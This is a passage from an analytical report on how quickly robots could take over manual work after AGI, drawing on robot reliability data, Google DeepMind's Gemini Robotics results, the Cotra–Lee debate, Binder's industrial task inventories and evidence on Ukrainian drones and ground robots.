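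A robot can't correct some errors, such as shattering a glass, and retrying doesn't help with a step it can't do at all. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra, without demonstrations to study, failed all eight of its attempts to insert a plug with two real arms. The formula also assumes that retries are independent, but a robot that misjudges the position of a shiny part once will probably misjudge it again.

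Proving that a robot is reliable takes far more trials than most laboratories run. *TAO-DA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 88.4% for a humanoid on one-armed tasks, usually with 20 trials per condition. A robot with a true success rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability. It takes about 300 consecutive successes to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 for the same confidence that it is below 0.01%. At one attempt every 30 seconds, 30,000 attempts would take a single robot 250 hours. An AGI could spread them across 100 robots and finish in 2.5 hours, but such a short test would provide almost no information about wear.

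### Which tasks robots can do commercially

In February 2026, Epoch AI published *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey that tried to separate impressive demonstrations from usable work. It graded 14 tasks on the reliability, speed and cost of the best robot of any shape, and on whether that robot could handle new objects and places (*transfer*). It counted only robots that sense their surroundings and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they repeat a fixed script.

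| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
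| Pilot | Robots do the work in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Robots do the work commercially and have proved their value | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks had reached real use, but only one of the 11 handling tasks had. Navigation needs less precision, because a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items at close to human speed, in an area without people, and calls for help when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to each one. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse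 robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

Elsewhere, the main bottleneck appears to be transfer, which means applying learned skills to new tasks, objects and places. Physical Intelligence's robot can open a lockbox and a door with keys, but the company hasn't shown it opening any other locks. The company's 52% average on Holson's "Olympic" chores also required training for each chore. Laundry and tidying are exceptions. One of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not trained in, and another tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, though often not on the first try.

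Most robots in the survey were three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, since robots can work longer hours and a household robot can work while its owner is out. For some tasks, though, slowness can cause failure, just as a cook who takes five times as long to turn an omelette will burn it.

Some of the grades rest on indirect evidence. The manufacturer of one underwater vehicle publishes no reliability figures, so Rivière and Denain inferred a success rate well above 99% from years of commercial use. But a customer might keep using a robot that fails often if employees can rescue it cheaply. Results also depend on who chooses the tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. That is far worse than most developers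 report, presumably because developers usually train their robots for the tasks whose results they publish.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 models

Google DeepMind released two robot models after the survey, and its results for individual tasks show how quickly robot performance is changing. The table gives success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the rates for the Apollo 2 humanoid, made by the US company Apptronik. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives the success rate for insertion with the Franka Duo, a pair of arms with simple grippers.

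| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up objects from a shelf | 76% |
| | Picking up objects from a table | 68% |
| | Picking up objects from the floor | 46% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-finger grippers | Precise insertion | 90% |
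| | General picking and placing | 74% |

Apollo was much better at unscrewing a bulb than at screwing one in, perhaps because a bulb has to line up with the thread only on the way in. The simple grippers mostly did better than the 22-joint hands, although the tasks differed. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the robots often paused to think. It also reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, considers true dexterity a distant goal and thinks robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

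A smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot itself, worked better on unfamiliar robots than the previous version did. After training on a few hours of data, it succeeded 53% of the time on an SO101 arm and 76% of the time on a two-armed robot called Dexmate, according to Google DeepMind (2026). The previous version succeeded 7% and 33% of the time. Moving a skill to a new machine is therefore becoming easier, but a factory would still need much higher reliability.

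Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with an earlier model, success rates rose from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 5% to 100% at serving pastries with tongs, from 0 to 70% at untying a ribbon bow, and from 0 to 40% at folding trousers. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30 to 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. These 30 to 100% gains are relative, so a 30% gain could mean an increase from 50% to 65%.

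The July and November figures aren't directly comparable. In November, the earlier model scored 0% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, whereas Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so either the task or the model must have differed. Still, Google DeepMind used the same types of robot in both months, which suggests most of the improvement came from software. This supports Cotra's view that bad brains are holding back today's robots.

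The company also tested the November model in the trial with Mercedes-Benz. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial as a proof of concept on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 had to take specified metal brackets from a bin and place them in containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网 quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model's performance considerably, and that it did only slightly worse on the real line. This is useful evidence of transfer to a new place, though the task stayed the same.

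Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a robot sorts one bracket every 30 seconds for 20 hours a day, or 2,400 brackets. At 96% it would make 96 mistakes a day. If a worker needed five minutes to deal with each one, they would take eight hours. At 99% they would take two hours, and at 99.9% only 12 minutes. A robot that noticed and corrected 39 out of every 40 of its mistakes would go from 96% to 99.9% without becoming any more dexterous. Google DeepMind has not disclosed the robot's pace, so the real workload could be quite different.

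### Long runs, human help and breakdowns

Robots with one narrow job have the best published records of sustained work. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports the total for Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, at the logistics company GXO. The other results below come from Rivière and Denain.

| Robot | Work and duration | Success | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
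| Dyna Robotics' DYNA-1 | Folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% of human speed | None |
| Dyna Robotics' laundry robot | Folded over 200,000 towels in three months | 99% passed inspection | Not given | Not given |
| Figure's humanoid | Sorted packages for one hour | At least 95% | A quarter of human speed | Recovered from its own mistakes |
| CATL's humanoids | Inserted connectors into battery packs; duration not given | 99% | Human speed | Not given |
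| Loki Robotics' cleaner | Worked eight-hour shifts for over six months | Not given | About a tenth of human speed | Remote operators handled many unusual cases |
| Digit | Moved over 100,000 totes at GXO | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The napkin run included only about five failures, and nobody had to step in. But napkins are uniform, cheap and hard to damage, so a bad fold does little harm. The result from CATL, a Chinese battery maker, is more surprising because its connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. If the figures hold up over a long period, they would be evidence that robots can already handle cables at work, though these connectors are easier to reach than ones inside a crowded cabinet.

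Digit's total of 100,000 totes is smaller than it sounds, because a single robot moving one tote every 30 seconds could reach it in about 830 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. A buyer would most like to know how often Digit stopped, who restarted it and which parts wore out.

The other figures also measure mistakes and output rather than mechanical failure. A robot could fold 99.4% of its napkins correctly and still need a new motor every month. Brooks said in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. By comparison, he noted, one German company sells over 1,000 kinds of simple two-jaw gripper. The Mercedes-Benz trial used jointed fingers on a production line, but it was a proof of concept and doesn't show how long they last.

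Batteries limit mobile robots too. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled ones run for 10 to 20 hours. A robot that stays at one workstation could use a cable or swap batteries, but this is harder for a robot that has to climb a pylon or work far from a building.

### How long the last failures took in other industries

Self-driving cars and delivery robots give some idea of how long a working machine takes to become common. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee uses both to argue for a long delay.

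Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago. Going from 99% to 99.99% means making a hundredth as many mistakes. If that took Waymo the entire decade, its error rate halved about every 18 months. At the same pace, a robot that now succeeds 96% of the time would take about eight years to reach 99.9% and 13 years to reach 99.99%.

This is only a rough guide, because a driving "case" is not the same as picking up a bracket. A car travelling at speed also has to be far more reliable than a robot that can stop and call for help. Some robot skills have improved much faster. On three factory and household tasks, Generalist reduced its failure rate from 36% to 1% in about five months, although it trained specifically for those tasks. Early progress on a fixed task can be very quick, but it is much less clear how long it takes to eliminate rare failures when they differ in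 every workplace.

Starship's delivery robots are a better comparison for wear and cost, because the basic task was already solved. The robots are wheeled boxes that carry food along pavements at about four miles an hour. Lee watched them at George Mason University six years before the conversation and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still far from ubiquitous. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that they needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch didn't earn enough to pay for rapid growth. Rivière and Denain found that food-delivery robots still worked only in small zones and wheeled ones occasionally got stuck in the middle of the road.

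AGI would remove some of these obstacles. It could supervise robots remotely and do much of the engineering without adding to the wage bill. But it would still need another robot or a person nearby to lift a stranded robot off the road or replace a worn wheel. Low profits might also matter less after AGI, because robots could do more valuable work than delivering lunch. Robots that built chips or power plants could earn enough to justify a much faster expansion.

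### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks AI that needs no human labour will probably exist within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. But Lee also thinks good enough AI software could arrive within ten years. They disagree mostly about whether today's robot bodies are nearly good enough, and how long it would take to make them durable and cheap.

Cotra reasons that factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so if the bodies are adequate and only their controllers are poor, a better AI would immediately have machines to operate. Forecasters could then extrapolate the growth in production, as they do for solar panels. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, factories would have built about 10 million humanoids after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. If production tripled annually, they would reach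 100 million in about nine years.

By Lee's standard of at least 100 million robots, Cotra's ten-year forecast requires production to grow faster than doubling, or specialised machines to do much of the work. Her forecast also allows for another route, in which superintelligent AI develops small, self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee disagrees about how quickly AI could invent such machines, so part of the gap between the two forecasts is unrelated to humanoids.

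Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably as production grows, but thinks durability is much harder to forecast. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Some of the body's advantages, such as the ability of a cut finger to heal, may depend on a different kind of technology from steel parts. Lee compares this with flight. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near building one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

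The burden of frequent breakdowns would depend on who does the repairs. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week and takes two hours to fix. A technician working 40 hours a week could look after 20 robots, so 10 million robots would need half a million technicians. If robots could do the repairs, each breakdown would take up about 1.4% of another robot's 140-hour working week. Even if they took four times as long as the technician, the share would be less than 6%. The fleet would still need a constant supply of spare parts, and today's robots are worst at work like reaching into a cramped joint to change a motor.

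Whether frequent repairs are worth paying for also depends on how fast the robot works. A robot working 140 hours a week at human pace, on work worth $30 an hour, would do $4,200 of work, more than enough to cover $1,000 of repairs every week. At a quarter of that pace it would do $1,050 of work, and the same repairs would use up nearly all of it. Lee says a robot that breaks down every week would not be economically viable. That holds for slow robots doing ordinary jobs, but it may not hold for faster ones. A better controller could make a fragile body worth using by making it work faster, as long as the extra speed didn't wear it out sooner.

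Lee also doubts that AI would have all the practical knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories might take decades, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge while the workers are still there, and that a sufficiently capable AI could recover much of it through experiments. This disagreement is again about intelligence, and AGI as defined here would do much to settle it in Cotra's favour. However, some of the knowledge may be physical, such as how a part feels when properly seated, and experiments on chip-making machines can be slow and expensive.

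Lee expects an intermediate stage, at least a decade before robots can do everything cheaply, in which AI could run a society by instructing people through cameras and earpieces. He thinks the AI would still need tens of millions of people, with the number depending on how many jobs require hands.

Cotra and Lee would use similar evidence to settle their disagreement. Cotra wants to track the quality of robot hands, humanoid production and how many people AI still depends on. Lee would watch whether humanoids spread or whether companies keep pairing cheap specialised robots with a person who does the last 1% of the job. Lee thinks that if humanoids took over a growing share of work, they could be doing all of it after a decade or so. So far, the improvement in Google DeepMind's models favours Cotra's view of controllers. Lee's argument about repair remains largely untested because companies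 have published little about how long their robots last.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Robots have tended to first do a task sooner than people expected, but to take longer than expected to do it widely. Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of the "Olympic" chores much sooner than Holson expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Goldberg's example of a task robots couldn't do, changing a light bulb, was out of date in less than a year.

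Moravec's 1991 timetable was about right on when robots would rehearse tasks in simulation, but its date for reasoning, the 2030s, was too late. AI systems were proving difficult theorems by 2026, although they ran in data centres rather than in robots.

Forecasts of widespread use have usually been too optimistic. Examples include Lee's expectation that delivery robots would soon be everywhere and the belief that self-driving cars would quickly get from 99% to 99.99%. Brooks says investors asked him in 2025 why his company was building wheeled warehouse robots when everyone knew that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. More than half that time has passed, and humanoids still do only a few narrow jobs, such as moving totes. The field's long history should have made those investors cautious. A computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks in 1961, and researchers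 at Waseda University in Tokyo built their first humanoid in the early 1970s.

These are only a few cases, and people remember spectacularly wrong forecasts better than roughly correct ones. But the pattern makes sense, because a first demonstration requires only one success on video, while widespread use requires reliability, durability and a price that customers will pay. AGI could shorten the wait for a first demonstration more than it shortens the later stages.

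Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. He also predicted that a profitable humanoid with some dexterity was at least ten years away, which can't be confirmed before late 2035. Digit already earns revenue moving totes for GXO, but that work requires little dexterity, and the contract doesn't show that Digit is profitable. Profit also depends on speed, wages and repair bills, so a breakthrough in dexterity alone would not prove Brooks wrong.

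## Task inventories: how much industrial work needs hands

Cotra and Lee argue about robots that could do whatever a person can do, but industry might not need robots that capable. If only a small part of essential work requires dexterity, clumsy robots could do most of the rest, and the lag would depend on what happened to the tasks they couldn't do. In 2026 Binder tried to estimate how much of the work requires dexterity by listing the tasks heavy industry depends on and asking what it would take to automate them once AGI exists.

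### An economy that only builds machines

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder first leaves out everything that machines would not need to make more machines. The calculation uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, coal and electricity that steelmakers use for every dollar of steel. Other tables cover the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder replaces all the workers with robots and computer chips, keeps every other production method the same, and looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if it reinvested all its output.

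In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, while making the robots takes only 1.4%. Consumer goods and most services nearly disappear, so robots would not need to nurse patients or wait tables. The whole economy could double in about a year.

Binder then breaks this economy's occupations into work activities using O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each job. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts them by what would have to replace the person.

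| What would replace the person | Share of tasks | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an AI working remotely | Over half | Data collection, paperwork, coordination |
| An AI connected to a vehicle or machine | 6% | Driving, operating cranes |
| Sensors that an AI reads | 8% | Checking instruments, measuring and judging parts |
| A robot that can move and handle things | 33% | Assembly, building work, repairs |

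Half of the manual work is in factories (roughly 16% of all the work), 32% is in the field (roughly 11%) and 18% is maintenance and repair (roughly 6%). The 15 largest occupations cover 56% of the manual work, and the rest is spread over many smaller trades.

Factories are the easiest places to automate, because engineers can design out most of the variation. Companies mostly use robot arms for long runs of identical work, since planning and installing a robot cell costs several times as much as the arm. An AGI could do the planning and revise it whenever the product changed. Maintenance is harder to automate, because breakdowns are irregular and a mechanic has to work around whatever is already there. Binder points out that part of the difficulty is finding the fault, which is mental work an AGI could do.

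### Redesigning the work

Binder guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, a few percent of the work would be impossible to automate. Most of that few percent would be work done by feel where the worker can't see, routing cables and other floppy things, and the finest handling. A larger share would be possible but awkward to automate, because the equipment is designed for human hands. Both shares depend on what robot hands can do, which tests with people controlling the hands have only partly established.

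Binder expects both to shrink as engineers change the work to suit the machines. A factory can build and test a complete electrical room and ship it as one unit, which leaves less wiring to do on site. Aviation companies and data centres already swap a failed module for a working one and repair the old one on a bench. Designers of new equipment can route cables where a robot can reach them and use connectors made for machines to join, like those used on the seabed.

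*Toward deep automation* argues that factories could need far less labour even if human-level robots prove impractical on a large scale. High-volume production can use many specialised machines that each make a single movement. Designing these machines and making their parts can be a costly bottleneck, but much of the cost is design work, which an AGI could do.

Redesign does little for equipment that already exists. Owners could scrap some of it early and pay people to maintain the rest. Old equipment would matter less in a fast-growing economy, because after the total stock doubles three times, at most an eighth of it would date from before the growth began. But somebody has to build the new equipment, so redesign partly replaces a design delay with a production delay.

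### How reliable the percentages are

The 33% depends heavily on how Binder classifies tasks. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gross and fine manipulation*, steering a truck and moving a computer mouse both count as using the hands, and typing counts as fine manipulation. By that standard, nearly every job needs hands. Binder instead classifies tasks by what automation would need after suitable changes, so measuring a part counts as perception even if a machinist does it by holding the part and a gauge. That makes sense for a new factory with built-in sensors, but in an old factory somebody has to install them.

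A more serious problem is that Binder weights each activity by the number of people who perform it, not by the hours they spend on it. If 8 of a welder's 20 listed activities are manual, they make up 40% of the welder's tasks, even if they fill most of the working day. The manual share of working time could therefore be well above a third, or below it.

The classification also reflects one author's judgment. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) instead collected over 4,500 ratings from more than 150 academics and industry experts on how easily particular tasks could be automated, then trained a model to extend the ratings to over 2,000 work activities. Those ratings were based on 2019 technology, so they can't replace Binder's judgments. But a similar survey that told experts to assume AGI would show how much they disagree about the manual tasks.

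Such a survey would help most in construction, the largest industry in the fast-growing economy Binder describes, but he did not grade its tasks one by one. He argues more generally that machines already do most of the digging and lifting, and that the remaining work is mostly coarse, such as joining buried pipes, tying steel reinforcement and bolting beams in place. He imagines groundwork being done by something like a small demolition robot with interchangeable tools, and work at height by a boom lift with robot arms instead of a basket.

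No such general construction robot is on sale. Binder thinks this is because nobody had a reason to build one without a controller clever enough to use it. That is plausible, but arms that can survive rain and grit still have to be developed and tested, and that time counts as design delay even if the work needs no new science. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

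### How a few unautomated tasks could limit output

Even accurate percentages would not show how much production could continue without people. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that adding up task shares is misleading when tasks depend on one another, because the result depends on where the bottlenecks are. Suppose a product goes through 100 processes, each with an independent 3% chance of including something robots can't do. The chance that robots could make the whole product is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Almost every such product would need a person for at least one process, even though robots could do 97% of the processes.

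Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this idea into a model of economic growth. In its simplest form, output is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. If the economy had unlimited amounts of every task except one, its output would equal the amount of that one task. In their simulation based on the historical record of US private business, automation gradually speeds up, but annual growth still reaches only 2.5% by 2075. That isn't a forecast for a world with AGI, which would presumably automate tasks much faster, but the same limit would apply to whatever tasks were left.

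Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to machines could move into the remaining tasks. If the remaining tasks take a share *s* of today's labour and the whole workforce moves into them, output can grow by a factor of

1/*s*

before it runs short of workers. With one task in 20 left for people, that is a 20-fold increase. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's equation, because moving workers into the scarce task raises the limit on output.

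If displaced workers do the last 5% of tasks, engineers have time to automate them. Binder expects electricity generation, one of the slower industries to expand, to double about four years after AGI and again two years later. If it then doubled every year or so, it would reach 20 times today's level eight or nine years after AGI. Taking that long to design machines for the remaining tasks might therefore hardly slow growth, provided the displaced workers could do those tasks and were in the right places.

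### The last 1% at every site

Lee doubts that people would be in the right places. In his conversation with Cotra, he mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99% of the work at each site, but somebody would still have to be there for the other 1%, so an AI could not gather all its remaining workers in one town. Mining, for example, is only about 1% of output in Binder's analysis, but nothing else can continue for long without it.

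Even a small share of tasks can require many workers if someone must always be on site to do them. Suppose 100,000 mines, power stations and factories each need one person present at all times. If each person works 40 hours a week, covering all 168 hours takes about 4.2 people per site, or 420,000 people, even if each site has only an hour of work a week that robots can't do. If that work could wait for a visit, and one travelling technician could look after ten sites, 10,000 people would be enough. Spare machines and swappable modules would make it easier for the work to wait, so redesign could reduce the number of people needed even where it didn't eliminate a task.

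Cotra asked whether millions of robots might need only thousands of people to fill the gaps, much as someone in an almost fully automated factory still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thought it would take millions of people, or possibly tens or hundreds of millions, because modern products have so many inputs from so many places. Neither had a count, and Cotra would like somebody to map the entire production chain for AI, including chip factories and power plants, and record what people and robots do at each stage. Binder's inventory is a step towards this, but it gives average shares of tasks across US industries, not the number of people a particular mine or chip factory would need.

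The share of work that still needs people therefore matters less for growth than for whether the economy could run without them. If people still had to do 3% of the work, output could grow about 33-fold before labour ran short. But an economy that needs 100 million workers today would still need 3 million to produce the same amount, and more as it grew. If those people stopped work, some essential supplies would run out.

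### AI-directed human labor

Until robots can do the remaining tasks, AI could tell people how to do them, as Davidson and Hadshar describe in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. The AI would also improve the factory's processes and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to come before fully automated factories because it requires no advance in robotics.

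They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, by combining three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People move from office jobs to physical work |

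Multiplying the three gives 12, which the essay rounds to 10. *The industrial explosion*, a forum version of the essay, suggests this could happen within a few years.

The estimate is probably too high for the economy as a whole. Top firms may lead partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the first two gains may count some of that advantage twice. They may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Twice as many steelworkers could not make ten times as much steel with the same furnaces, even with expert direction. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about six years to quadruple even with robots replacing all human labour. Davidson and Hadshar call their essay a rough research note and have limited confidence in its numbers.

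However, people could make up for clumsy robots without raising output tenfold. Binder notes that if automation cut the labour needed for a building to a tenth of today's, the existing construction workforce could put up ten times as many buildings. Displaced office workers could join them. An AI could tell a novice which panel to open and which cable to reach for, and the novice could do the rest of the work by touch. Skilled handwork such as welding would take longer to learn, however good the instructions.

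This arrangement would greatly reduce the economic cost of a design delay, but AI would still depend on people. Regulation could slow the arrangement's spread, and workers could refuse to take part. Lee hopes people would not tolerate a whole society run this way.

### How much delay production could hide

Building robots in large numbers would take years even if their design were finished. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual work, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually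 two years or more in the West. Precision gearboxes are the scarcest component, and the world currently makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands with many joints could triple the number of gearboxes each robot needs, so more dexterous designs might also be slower to produce.

If output grew at a steady rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 7 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would have built nearly 6 million humanoids. Doubling output every year after that would bring the total to 100 million, Lee's lower estimate of the number needed, about six and a half years after the surge began. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots, so AGI might shorten it. A better hand that took three years to design would be ready while most of those robots were still unbuilt, and would cause little extra delay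 if it fitted the existing arms. Work on the last few percent of tasks could therefore overlap with production. But the surge begins only once robots are useful enough for investors to pay for the factories, so the time spent designing the first robot worth building in millions would still add to the delay.

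## Battlefield evidence: how much dexterity automated force needs

Some military work can be done without hands. Drones now make most of the strikes in Ukraine, but people still build, load, charge and repair them, and much of that work takes as much dexterity as any factory job. Armies could therefore automate the fighting well before the upkeep. They would not yet have an automated force, which must also supply and repair itself.

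The table divides military work into four kinds. The grades are rough judgments, and most of the evidence for them comes from Ukraine.

| Kind of work | Dexterity needed | Reliability needed | Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying or driving a weapon | Almost none | Low, if the machine is cheap and someone can try again | Drones make most strikes, nearly always with a human operator |
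| Carrying supplies and casualties | Little on the journey, more at each end | Low for supplies, higher for casualties | Robots make most deliveries in some units |
| Loading and repairing machines | Moderate to high | High | People do this work |
| Holding ground among people | Little to keep an area empty, a lot to search a house | High | Robots have held or taken single positions; soldiers clear buildings |

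### Strikes from the air

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The Defence Ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*).

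Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch founded in 2024, have 2.5% of the armed forces' personnel and make 35% of the hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. That is about 21 times as many hits per person as in the rest of the armed forces. The ratio overstates the branch's advantage, because the rest includes medics, drivers and clerks, but the figures still show that relatively few people can do a large share of the destruction.

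Ukraine supplies nearly all these figures, and they don't always agree. It says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 in late November, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. Part of the gap may be because some robots survived a hit or were hit more than once. Ukrainian units also earn points for verified missions and can exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to log everything they do, so some of the growth in official totals may come from better record-keeping. The checks are fairly strict for Russian drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) says that units film every hit and a second body verifies it.

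### Supply runs that often fail

Ground robots mostly carry things. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that they made 7,511 supply and evacuation trips in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, so the number doubled about every four months. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one brigade with a dedicated robot battalion, roughly 95% of tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat.

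The most advanced units now depend on ground robots. One regiment uses them for up to 90% of its deliveries, and a battalion commander put the share for the whole Third Army Corps at about 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). But Korshak, the Kyiv Post's military correspondent, guessed in *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots* around the end of 2025 that less than 10% of Ukraine's armed forces had seriously moved from ordinary vehicles to ground robots. The number of units using any ground robots nearly doubled between January and May 2026, from 117 to 230.

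These robots are far less reliable than a factory would accept. A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that in some conditions they fail to arrive four times out of five. At that rate, a unit would need an average of five attempts per delivery. Korshak says a basic model costs about $25,000, so if every failure destroyed the robot, each delivery would cost an average of about $100,000 in lost robots.

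An army may still accept a low success rate, because the alternative is to send soldiers over the same ground. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to reach a soldier who had spent 33 days stranded near Russian positions, and the seventh brought him back alive. Armies can therefore use robots with success rates too low for a production line, as long as the machines are cheap and nobody is riding on them.

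Better hands would prevent few of these failures. Mines, drones and rough ground stop many of the robots, and others lose contact with their operators. Bidochko writes that many early models had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres or more and may take a robot hours to cover. By mid-2026, according to Bidochko, Russia was fielding systems built to jam the satellite link used by Korshak's contacts, who had thought jamming it was impractical.

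A robot that could drive itself wouldn't need the link, but very few can. The head of one robotics company estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that autonomy is difficult because putting enough computing power on the robot makes it more expensive and complex, while putting it elsewhere brings back the vulnerable link. AGI running in a data centre would depend on that link just as a human operator does.

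Armies that lose too many robots may also have to go back to using soldiers. Ukraine says its attacks on Russian ground robots have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again.

### The people behind the machines

Robots keep soldiers out of the most dangerous area. RAND points out that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed, but that remote operation doesn't drastically reduce the number of personnel.

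Korshak visited a brigade with dozens of ground robots and estimated that 200 to 250 people ran them. If "dozens" meant 50, that would be four or five people per robot. He compared a mission to launching a fighter jet. Besides the operator, a mission involves two intelligence specialists, a mechanic, someone to haul the robot forward on a trailer, a team to guard it, and two commanders. The brigade was short of operators and mechanics, so it already had more robots than it could keep running.

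Five of these eight roles consist of watching screens, interpreting information and giving orders. AGI could do all five, so it could put idle robots to work immediately, without new hardware. A self-driving truck might do the hauling. The mechanic's job would remain, along with most of the physical preparation and probably some of the guarding.

People still have to load and unload every driverless delivery. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tons a month by January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. At 250 kilograms per trip, that would take 40 trips a day. Bidochko lists loading and unloading among the tasks that researchers in Kyiv want to automate soon. Automating them may not require dexterous hands, because armies could pack supplies in standard crates that a simple machine can lift, much as factories redesign work for robots. A soldier at the far end would still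 have to unpack the crates.

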